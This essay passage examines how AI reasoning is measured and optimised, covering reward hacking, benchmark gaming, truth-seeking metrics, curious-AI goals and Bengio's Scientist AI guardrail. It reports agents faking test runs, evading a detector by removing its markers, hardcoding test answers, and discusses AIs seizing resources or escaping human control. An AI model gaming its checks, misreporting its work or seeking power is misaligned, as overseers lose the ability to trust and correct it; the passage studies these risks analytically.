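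Suppose the authority cares equally about accurate forecasts and clear warnings but measures only accuracy. The dam AI has 100 units of effort, and each quality is the square root of the effort it receives. The best split is 50 and 50, which gives a total quality of 14.1. If $r$ and both values of $w$ are 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the AI puts 80 units into accuracy and 20 into clarity, and the total is 13.4. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, it puts 99 units into accuracy and the total falls to 10.9.

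Wang and Huang then argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because tools also have to work together. Ten tools make 45 pairs, so with the tools themselves there could be 55 things to check. A hundred tools make 4,950 pairs, or 5,050 things to check. If developers can run only five checks per tool, their coverage falls from 91% to 10%.

The first result follows from the assumptions, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. The paper compares the agent with an ideal agent that has the same resources, and counts any shortfall as reward hacking. Training on an incomplete measure could therefore improve everything and still produce what the paper calls reward hacking. If the dam AI's effort doubles to 200 units with $\lambda$ at 0.5, the clarity of its warnings rises from 4.5 to 6.3, although nobody measures clarity.

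Wang and Huang's treatment of single scores is the weakest part of their argument. They say that an overall score counts as just one dimension, however sophisticated the evaluator, because it compresses every quality into one number. But a single number can depend on all the qualities. If the authority could score the dam AI on accuracy plus clarity, with the right weights, the AI would do best by choosing the ideal split between the two. The distortion comes from leaving qualities out or weighting them wrongly, which is often unavoidable in practice but doesn't follow from using a single number.

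The model also assumes that effort spent on one quality doesn't improve the others. A better understanding of the river would probably improve both forecasts and warnings, and Wang and Huang acknowledge that such overlap weakens the effect. Another problem is that the argument about tools relies on the share of qualities that the evaluation covers. Dividing the same task into more or fewer qualities can change that share, and thousands of the pairs might hardly matter.

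Experiments with programming agents give some support to the argument about larger tasks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, but not the tests that combined those features as real users would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the tests.

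The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden results grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more attempts to improve their programs didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. The researchers call the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it may be ordinary failure, since combining features is harder than building them separately. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which is consistent with that explanation. Whatever the cause, the visible score is misleading for someone choosing an agent.

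### Seven measures of truth-seeking

The most direct attempt to test measures of better thinking against each other is *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, which Tianyi (Alex) Qiu posted on LessWrong in November 2025. Because truth-seeking is hard to define directly, Qiu listed seven ways to fail at it and looked for a measure of each.

| Failure | Measure |
|---|---|
| Hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail | AI judge that uses a debate |
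| Avoiding offence at the expense of the facts | The same judge |
| Repeating common wisdom | The same judge |
| Confirmation bias | Martingale Score |
| Sycophancy that affects the reasoning | Loss of performance when a user backs a false but easily defended answer |
| Inconsistent beliefs | Mutual predictability, extended to free text |
| Claims too vague to test | How much an answer helps another model predict search results |

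The debate-based judge was the best of about a dozen designs. After calibration on three examples labelled by people, its ratings of answers to hard conceptual questions correlated at 0.595 with human ratings. If the human ratings were correct and the judge's errors were independent and bell-shaped, about 35% of the apparent gain from selecting answers by the judge's ratings would be real. The share could easily be lower with training, because a model can learn to produce answers that the judge overrates. Qiu notes that it's unclear whether the correlation would survive optimisation.

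The last measure failed because different predictor models gave conflicting results about which answers were helpful, which made it unreliable. It also had no correlation with the ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The mutual predictability measure did correlate with those ratings, even after Qiu allowed for the length and style of the answers. This is limited support, since LMArena measures which answers people prefer, and people can prefer a confident answer that is false.

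Training against one of the seven failures mostly didn't reduce the others, which suggests that they don't all come from a single weakness. When Qiu trained models on one measure and tested them on another, the training was useless or harmful about half the time. None of these training runs improved accuracy on forecasting questions. Instructions that made models better at forecasting were also no more likely to make them better at judging academic papers.

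In one encouraging exception, Qiu rewarded a model for mentioning the considerations that people had raised about a question, without penalising it for adding others or reaching a different conclusion. The model improved greatly on other subjects and other measures. It seemed to get better at thinking of considerations, but not obviously better at weighing them. As with rubrics, a model could earn this reward by listing everything. Qiu then trained the model on the Brier score, which might have taught it to weigh the considerations, but this worked poorly.

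Qiu concludes that truth-seeking is probably a cluster of separate abilities, so developers need several measures. But some of the measures may be poor, which would also prevent training on one from improving another. The study can't separate these explanations, and Qiu presents it as exploratory. It's also dated, because the models that the debate-based judge compared were all from before mid-2024, and newer models might transfer what they learn more widely.

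### Broad scores and test set-ups

A broad score should be harder to game than a narrow one, because a developer would have to find tricks for many tests at once. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) uses ten abilities from a well-established theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory and visual processing. Each counts for 10% of the total, and 100% means matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which the total alone does not show. Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework also lists ten abilities, but it compares a system with a sample of people on each one to produce a profile.

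Equal weighting is a choice about what matters, as it is for any set of questions. Tests designed for people may measure something different in machines. A person with a good memory for facts usually has other abilities too, but a language model can store an enormous number of facts and be unable to recall yesterday's conversation.

The research group Epoch AI avoids choosing abilities by estimating a single capability from many benchmarks. Its index treats the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as roughly

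$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Because the method estimates all these numbers together, it can compare models that took different tests. But if a developer trains a model on several of the benchmarks, the index will register an increase in capability.

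Psychologists use *factor analysis* to find a few underlying abilities that explain many test scores. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, also cautions that when researchers apply it to language models, the main "ability" they find is often little more than the model's size. Kearns's statistical model, which accounts for size separately and allows for measurement error, predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on size and performance trends.

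Even a well-designed test can give very different scores depending on the *harness*, the software that controls what a model sees, what it can remember and how it acts. ARC-AGI-3 places AI agents in interactive puzzles without telling them the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, which lets a model keep notes as it goes. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports a score of 99.9% with OpenAI's harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page featured the higher figure.

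The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, but Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this too needed a special set-up. With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. Changing the harness therefore changed the score by about 30 points, while moving from one version to the next with the standard harness changed it by fewer than eight.

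The higher, adapted score shows what a customer could get from the model with suitable software, while the lower, standard score is better for comparing models under the same conditions. But someone who compared one developer's adapted score with another's standard score would learn very little about which model reasons better.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

The pressure on a benchmark is especially strong when an agent can change its own program to score better. The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps a collection of programming agents. It repeatedly picks one, lets it rewrite its own code, and tests the result on programming problems. Over one run, the best agent's score on a set of real software repairs rose from 20% to 50%. Much of this improvement was probably real, because the changes also helped with other language models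 and programming languages.

The agents also gamed their scores. Some reported that they had run tests when they hadn't. The researchers then scored agents on avoiding such false reports. One agent kept making them but got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' detector relied on.

Such behaviour is fairly common. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, some by making discoveries and others by exploiting flaws. In one, an agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to appear successful. The collection shows that researchers who know their field well can fail to anticipate how a system will earn its score, although a set of striking cases can't show how often systems cheat.

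### A test protocol

The water authority could test a measure before relying on it as follows:

1. Write a large pool of specific requirements for the dam AI, each with a pass mark. One might be a low Brier loss on river heights, another a clear warning before each simulated flood, and another good forecasts in an unfamiliar valley.
2. Set a random part of the pool aside before training starts, and keep it from both the AI and the people training it.
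3. Train several copies on the measure under test, from no optimisation to far more than the authority plans to use. Vary the number of training steps, and the number of versions from which developers pick the best.
4. Score each copy three times: on the training measure with the questions used in training, on the same measure with fresh questions, and on the hidden requirements with fresh questions. Use the same harness throughout.
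5. Score a few deliberate cheats as well, such as a forecaster that always answers 50% or a judge's favourite phrases with no content.

Suppose the results are:

| Optimisation | Training measure, old questions | Training measure, fresh questions | Hidden requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Light | 70 | 68 | 67 |
| Moderate | 82 | 78 | 70 |
| Heavy | 95 | 90 | 58 |

The gap between the first two columns of scores comes from luck and memorised questions. The larger gap between the last two suggests that the AI is exploiting the measure, or has learned something too narrow to help elsewhere. Optimising for the measure helps here up to a moderate point, then does harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found this pattern of improvement followed by decline in a wide range of simulated environments, and derived two training methods that provably avoid the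 decline.

Once the authority has used the hidden requirements to decide when to stop, they are no longer independent evidence about the version it chose. It needs a second hidden set for a final check. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, calculated how large such a set should be. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and the authority wants at most a chance $\delta$ of accepting an AI that misses more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all requirements by more than a margin $\gamma$. It's enough to draw

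$$n=\left\lceil\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil \text{ requirements, with } k=\left\lceil\frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2}\right\rceil \text{ fresh examples of each,}$$

and to accept the AI only if it passes all of them. With $\delta$ at 5% and both $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ at 0.1, that means 60 requirements with 35 examples each, or 2,100 examples. The check is strict, since a good AI that only just meets a requirement could fail it by bad luck.

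The guarantee covers only the kinds of requirement in the pool. If nobody thought to include trout, an AI could pass all 60 and still kill the fish. The result also applies only to one fixed system, so a measure that survived this test could fail with a more capable AI that finds better tricks. The authority would have to repeat the test with each major new version.

Fresh questions are easiest to find for forecasts, because new events keep supplying answers. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from the research organisation Forethought, also suggests training models only on text from before a certain date, so that researchers can test them on later events without waiting. But Forethought expects ground truth to become one of the main bottlenecks in building AI tools that help people find out what is true, along with computing power and public trust. Programming agents improved quickly partly because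 a computer can check whether code works, but there is no comparable way to check whether a new way of thinking about a philosophical problem clarifies it or only feels satisfying.

Forethought thinks that developers can make AI tools fairly useful without solving this problem, by relying on the underlying models' general good sense. It becomes serious when they try to make the tools excellent. Human judgement is one substitute for ground truth, but it becomes relatively more expensive as AI automates the rest of the research. AI judges are cheaper, but their small errors could grow as each generation of systems helps to train the next. The authority's protocol has the same weakness on questions with no independent answer. If the hidden judges reward the same empty arguments as the training judge does, the scores in all three columns will rise together.

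## Better thinking as an AI's final goal

Suppose the water authority finds a measure of good thinking that passes all its tests. It could use that measure to train the dam AI while giving the AI some other aim, such as keeping the town dry. Or it could try to make better thinking the AI's final goal, so that the AI would seek to understand the river as an end in itself.

The dam's turbines supply the town with electricity. If the AI cares only about understanding the river, it has a reason to take the town's share to run more simulations. Elon Musk has argued that an AI with a broader version of this goal would still be good for people. The philosopher Nick Land expects the most capable minds to value intelligence for its own sake, and welcomes the prospect. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a system that understands the world but has no goals. A useful test of all these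 views is to ask what the system would do with people, energy and matter that could serve its inquiry.

### Would a curious AI keep people around?

In July 2023 Musk introduced his AI company, xAI, and said its purpose was to understand the universe. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quotes him as saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He thought a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than the absence of humanity. He preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

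The argument has three steps:

1. Developers can give an AI the final goal of understanding the universe.
2. Such an AI would find a universe with people in it more interesting than one without them.
3. It would therefore keep people alive and let them flourish.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies seldom benefit. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, and make half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basics, then switch to simulations that take fewer resources. Even if it began by studying how people flourish, it would eventually learn enough and could turn to other experiments. Researchers have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to experiments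 such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

The second step depends on what "interesting" means. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity would rank something people find very boring as the most interesting thing. Random noise is more complex than a person by some measures, and it can hold the attention of an AI that seeks surprise, as the noisy television did. A definition that ranks people above noise has to weight some truths more than others, which requires the value judgement that Musk hoped to avoid.

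Alexander also doubts that anyone could give an AI this goal. Suppose developers reward an AI whenever it acts curious, and it finds lost Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It may have learned to want knowledge of every atom in the solar system, and might later destroy the solar system because it could know everything about an empty one. Or it may be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate its picture of the world. Developers face this problem with any goal. But if an AI follows orders, people can tell it to stop, while one that cares only about satisfying its curiosity has no reason to listen.

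Musk gave a better defence in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that by eliminating humanity, an AI would gain very few extra robots or solar cells and lose the chance to see how humanity develops, which would interest it more than extra copies of the same robot. He is right about the resources up to a point. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that already collected the rest would give up almost no light by leaving Earth alone. Destroying humanity would also be irreversible, and the AI can't know which questions about people it will want to ask in a thousand years.

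This is a decent reason for a curious AI to be careful with the only civilisation it knows. But until the AI has built a lot of equipment in space, Earth holds nearly all the energy and factories it can use, so leaving people alone would mean giving up much of both. Patel also objected that, although people are more interesting than rocks, the AI could turn the same matter into something more interesting than people. Musk's answer about variety doesn't fully answer this objection because, as Patel pointed out, the AI could design a million kinds of robot.

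The defence also gives an AI a reason to protect only a small fraction of people. A random sample of 10,000 people is usually enough to estimate a percentage for the whole population to within one point, so an AI studying human behaviour would learn much less from each additional billion. Patel pointed out that people are also trying to understand the universe but haven't expanded the chimpanzees' territory. Musk replied that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have chosen to protect them in reserves. His argument supports roughly that treatment for people, and he doesn't expect them to control an AI vastly more intelligent than they are.

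Musk said he would also tell Grok, xAI's model, to remember to expand human consciousness. If a desire to understand the universe reliably led to that, the reminder would be unnecessary. Patel questioned this link, pointing out that some excellent physicists worked for the Nazis. Musk answered that scientists trapped in a system will do their physics within it. That may excuse some of them, but it also illustrates Patel's point, since seeking the truth about physics didn't determine what their work was for. Musk acknowledged that his claims were only probabilities.

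In the dam example, his argument gives the AI a reason to keep some residents alive, but no reason to leave them their electricity unless it is studying how people live with it.

### Thinking as a means to other goals

An intelligent AI might not be curious. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of π or counting the grains of sand on a beach. One minor exception is a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't imply that every combination is easy to build.

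Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same means. An AI that wants digits of π can calculate more of them if it survives, keeps its goal, thinks better, and gets better technology and more resources. The theorems about power-seeking give a similar result about keeping options open. He warns that such an AI would have a reason to remove threats to itself, which might include people, and adds that people "certainly constitute physical resources".

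Most intelligent agents have some reason to think better even if they don't value thinking for itself. But they can lose this reason. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Similarly, an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and an agent with inconsistent beliefs may have no reason to fix them if it never expects to meet a bookmaker who could exploit them.

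An AI that wants better thinking as an end has no reason to stop once its thinking is good enough for some other purpose. If the dam AI wanted to understand the river only to keep the town dry, it might decide after a year that more simulations weren't worth the electricity. If understanding were its final goal, every extra simulation that taught it something would be a reason to take more power. A limited final goal doesn't guarantee restraint either. In Bostrom's example, an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32.

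### Does competition favour minds that love thinking?

Land doubts that thinking remains only a means. He argues that nature has produced final values only by exaggerating things that were useful, and that intelligence is the most useful thing. He concludes that a mind that keeps improving itself will outcompete one held back by some other goal. Land calls the desire to think, wherever it leads, the *will-to-think*.

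Land imagines that someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land argues that Gandhi can't give a reason for refusing without already trusting thought. But a person can trust thought to help them choose without valuing thought above everything else. Gandhi could reason carefully, conclude that the pill might turn him into a murderer, and decline it.

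Land combines three claims that need separate support: that an AI could value intelligence for its own sake, that AIs probably will, and that this would be good. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis already allows the first. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 post influenced by Land, focuses on the second. It accepts that a brilliant AI devoted to paperclips could exist, but argues that we shouldn't expect such a goal to survive realistic training, self-modification and competition.

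The post mainly argues that keeping a narrow goal puts an AI at a disadvantage. As the paperclip AI's understanding of physics changes, it must keep working out what counts as a paperclip. It must also reject changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that aim directly at greater capability. The post predicts that those rivals would win a long contest.

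The post also draws on human history, noting that evolution gave people drives to explore the next valley and gain status, which led them to develop cosmology, category theory and rockets. This is reasonable evidence that goals can change a lot when minds become more capable, but weaker evidence that goals turn into a love of intelligence, since people who build rockets still care about food and their children.

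Commenters replied that an AI could value intelligence purely as a means and compete just as well as one that values it for its own sake. The paperclip AI could improve itself for a billion years, as its rivals do, and start making paperclips only when no rival remained. The post already argues against this reply on the grounds that competition also tests whether an agent's motives hold up under reflection and surprises.

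The disagreement depends partly on how the resources needed to keep a goal grow. If the paperclip AI lost 1% of its resources to keeping its goal each time the competitors doubled in size, it would have only 37% as much as an otherwise equal rival after 100 doublings. But a stored definition of a paperclip doesn't have to grow with the AI, so keeping it might soon take a negligible share of the AI's resources. The rival also needs a definition of its goal, intelligence, which is much harder to define than a paperclip.

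Loving thought could even be a handicap. Suppose an agent spends a share $x$ of its energy on thinking, which makes the rest of its energy more productive, so that its resources grow at a continuous rate of

$$g(x)=(1-x)\sqrt{x}.$$

Growth is fastest when $x$ is one third. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run would choose that share. An agent that values thinking for its own sake and spends half its energy on it would grow at a rate of 0.354 instead of 0.385. After 100 units of time, it would have about one twenty-third of the other agent's resources.

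The formula is invented, but it illustrates the commenters' point that thinking uses energy, so competition favors more of it only when the benefits outweigh the energy used. Ants do very well with tiny brains. One commenter imagined "locusts", self-copying probes just clever enough to spread through space and consume its energy. Others answered that humans control far more of Earth's resources than any less intelligent species, and that the winning side in a conflict would probably use some very intelligent minds. But even if intelligent minds win, they may value intelligence only as a means to other goals.

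The post accepts that lock-in is a strong objection to its argument. An AI with a narrow goal might need to win only once, and could then suppress every competitor. The post replies that a permanent ruler would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully model. That would take a lot of intelligence, but the intelligence would still serve the narrow goal.

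The post also suggests that an AI clever enough to win would probably notice that its goal was an accident of training. But it might notice and not mind, just as people can know that evolution gave them their love for their children and go on loving them. Bostrom also argues that an agent has a reason to protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve what it wants now if it still wants it later. He allows for exceptions, such as dropping part of a goal that takes more resources to store than it is likely to be worth, but these don't favour intelligence in particular as a goal.

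The post says its argument would be weaker if capable models kept their literal training targets even as their picture of the world changed greatly, or if agents that seek intelligence regularly lost to agents with narrow goals in complex environments. Researchers could test both, but the post reports no such experiments. For now, the claim that competition will produce minds that love thinking is a conjecture, much harder to defend than the claim that it will produce minds that think well.

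### Goals that shift with understanding

Greater intelligence could change an AI's goals without leading every AI to the same goal. Jessica Taylor, whose work the post cites, calls this the *obliqueness thesis*. If goals are "orthogonal" to intelligence, an AI can get smarter without its goals changing. If they are "diagonal", all AIs converge on the same goal as they get smarter. Taylor thinks real minds fall between the two, because thinking changes what they value but doesn't fully determine it.

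Suppose the dam AI values "the river", by which it means the water between the banks. It then discovers that much of the flow moves through gravel beneath the valley floor. It has to decide whether underground water is part of the river, and its old goal doesn't settle the question. An AI that includes the groundwater and one that doesn't could act very differently in a drought, even though they started with the same goal and learned the same facts.

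Taylor finds a similar pattern in logical inductors, which are reasoners that assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Their probabilities for statements that can't be proved or disproved may settle at many different values, but they still change as the reasoner thinks longer, because they have to fit better with its other beliefs. These probabilities therefore differ from ordinary beliefs, which converge on the truth, and from fixed values, which don't change with more thinking.

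This seems more plausible than either extreme for a mind that keeps learning. It is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which leaves open how stable each combination of intelligence and goals would be. It also creates a problem for anyone who hopes to choose an AI's goal once and rely on it forever, because the goal's meaning may shift as the AI learns, and not necessarily towards what people want.

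None of this shows that an AI devoted to intelligence would be good. Land cheers on a superintelligence that escapes human control and turns the solar system into computing machinery. The post argues more cautiously that a universe with richer understanding, agency and beauty could have value even if humans were no longer central to it. But it explicitly offers no guarantee that humans would be safe, and says a real superintelligence might not care whether they survive.

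Such an AI would use people, energy and matter in whatever way increased its intelligence most. At the dam, it might keep supplying the engineers with power as long as their ideas helped it more than extra simulations would. Once the simulations became more useful, it would no longer have a reason to leave the engineers any electricity.

### Understanding without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building an AI that explains the world without trying to change it. This Scientist AI would have a world model that generates theories to explain its data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It could help scientists, help developers build more capable AIs safely, and act as a *guardrail* that estimates the risks of another AI's proposed actions and blocks the dangerous ones.

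The Scientist AI could also help design experiments. Suppose water is seeping through the dam, and engineers have two theories of the cause that seem equally likely. The AI can use its predictions to calculate how much the engineers should expect to learn from a dye test and how much from another month of pressure readings. People then decide whether to run the dye test, and the AI has no stake in their decision.

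*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* develops the design further. Its central requirement is *consequence-invariant* training, which never favours a version of the predictor because of what its answers cause. The developers train it on a fixed set of data. They may not choose between saved versions based on which forecast better after release, since that could favour a version whose forecasts made events easier to predict. They may add what happened to the data for a later training run.

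This removes the incentive that led the dam AI to declare a water shortage certain or impossible, but some choices about outcomes remain. As in the bank run example, several forecasts may each come true if people read them. A program around the predictor, called the *scaffold*, would then choose between them by explicit rules that people can inspect. Someone has to write those rules, including one for choosing the forecast in which the bank survives over the one in which it fails.

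The scaffold also has the predictor estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system gives an answer and if it gives none. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and withholds the answer if answering raises the log-odds by more than a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, and the town has a 1% chance of flooding if the AI gives no advice. If its advice would raise the chance to 2%, the difference is 0.70 and the scaffold releases the advice. If the advice would raise it to 3%, the difference is 1.12 and the scaffold withholds it. Again, people have to choose the threshold and decide what counts as harm.

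The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, so a predictor that consistently understated the danger could get harmful answers past it. The paper proves a limit on the chance that training produces such a predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\,R .$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training has favoured any of them. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

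The paper argues that $R$ is tiny because a serious harmful plan would require many coordinated errors. If a plan required the predictor to understate the danger in 20 separate checks, and each error had an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 20 would be $10^{-20}$. But a hidden goal could cause all 20 errors at once, and then multiplying their chances would be wrong because the errors wouldn't be independent. The paper's response is that predictors with such goals would still be rare, and that consequence-invariant training gives no direct signal that would lead to them. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish that $R$ and $C$ are small, and the paper doesn't measure either for a real network.

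The proof also covers only the predictor's own hidden aims, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or groups of predictors that interact. It doesn't show that the training data contain enough information to recognise every danger. The design is incomplete too, since the paper lists requirements for turning ordinary text into suitable training data but gives no finished method.

### Can a system predict well without steering?

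Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* that nobody can build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts. Predicting the physical world sometimes requires new theories, and testing those theories requires experiments. A researcher halfway through building an apparatus may discover that it needs stronger magnets and have to change the plan. Even deciding what to think about next is a form of steering, because it means choosing the right mental tool for a longer-term purpose. A system that becomes extremely good at prediction will therefore also have become good at steering.

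Bengio and colleagues can answer the point about experiments by dividing the work. The predictor estimates what each experiment would reveal, and people or the scaffold get the magnets. The predictor doesn't benefit from seeing the experiment succeed, because its current training uses only data that people have already collected. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because dividing the work may slow research. A company that lets its AI order magnets and change plans could overtake one in which people approve each step, and the slower company would then face pressure to give its scaffold more freedom.

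The point about choosing thoughts is harder to answer, because the Scientist AI does choose them. One of its parts, the *Explainer*, suggests statements that might help with a question, and the predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. To help forecast seepage, the Explainer might suggest that a drain has clogged. Choosing useful suggestions is steering in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. But the Explainer steers a line of reasoning towards a good explanation of existing data, which doesn't require any preference about what happens to the dam.

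The main disagreement is about whether a powerful search for good explanations would eventually produce a system with goals in the outside world. The proponents expect that people could spot such goals by reading the Explainer's statements, which are in ordinary language. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that some of the system's internal beliefs might not be expressible in words. An inner part of the network could then give coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. The proponents have made this less likely by never rewarding it, but they haven't ruled it out.

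*AI Safety* (2026) proposes combining the predictor with independent checks and controls on the rest of the system. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the predictor could estimate the possible harm, but other safeguards would also apply. The paper also suggests that a predictor that doesn't imitate people might be safer, because current models learn from human writing and may pick up human drives along with the facts. This could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AIs.

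If the design works, the predictor has no use of its own for people, energy or matter. It would answer a question about the town's electricity without trying to obtain any. But the authority could write a scaffold that repeatedly asked the predictor which action would reveal the most about the river, and then took that action. Together they would form a knowledge-seeking agent, which might flood the town to see how the water moved. The Scientist AI's safety therefore depends partly on nobody using it to pursue better thinking as a final goal.
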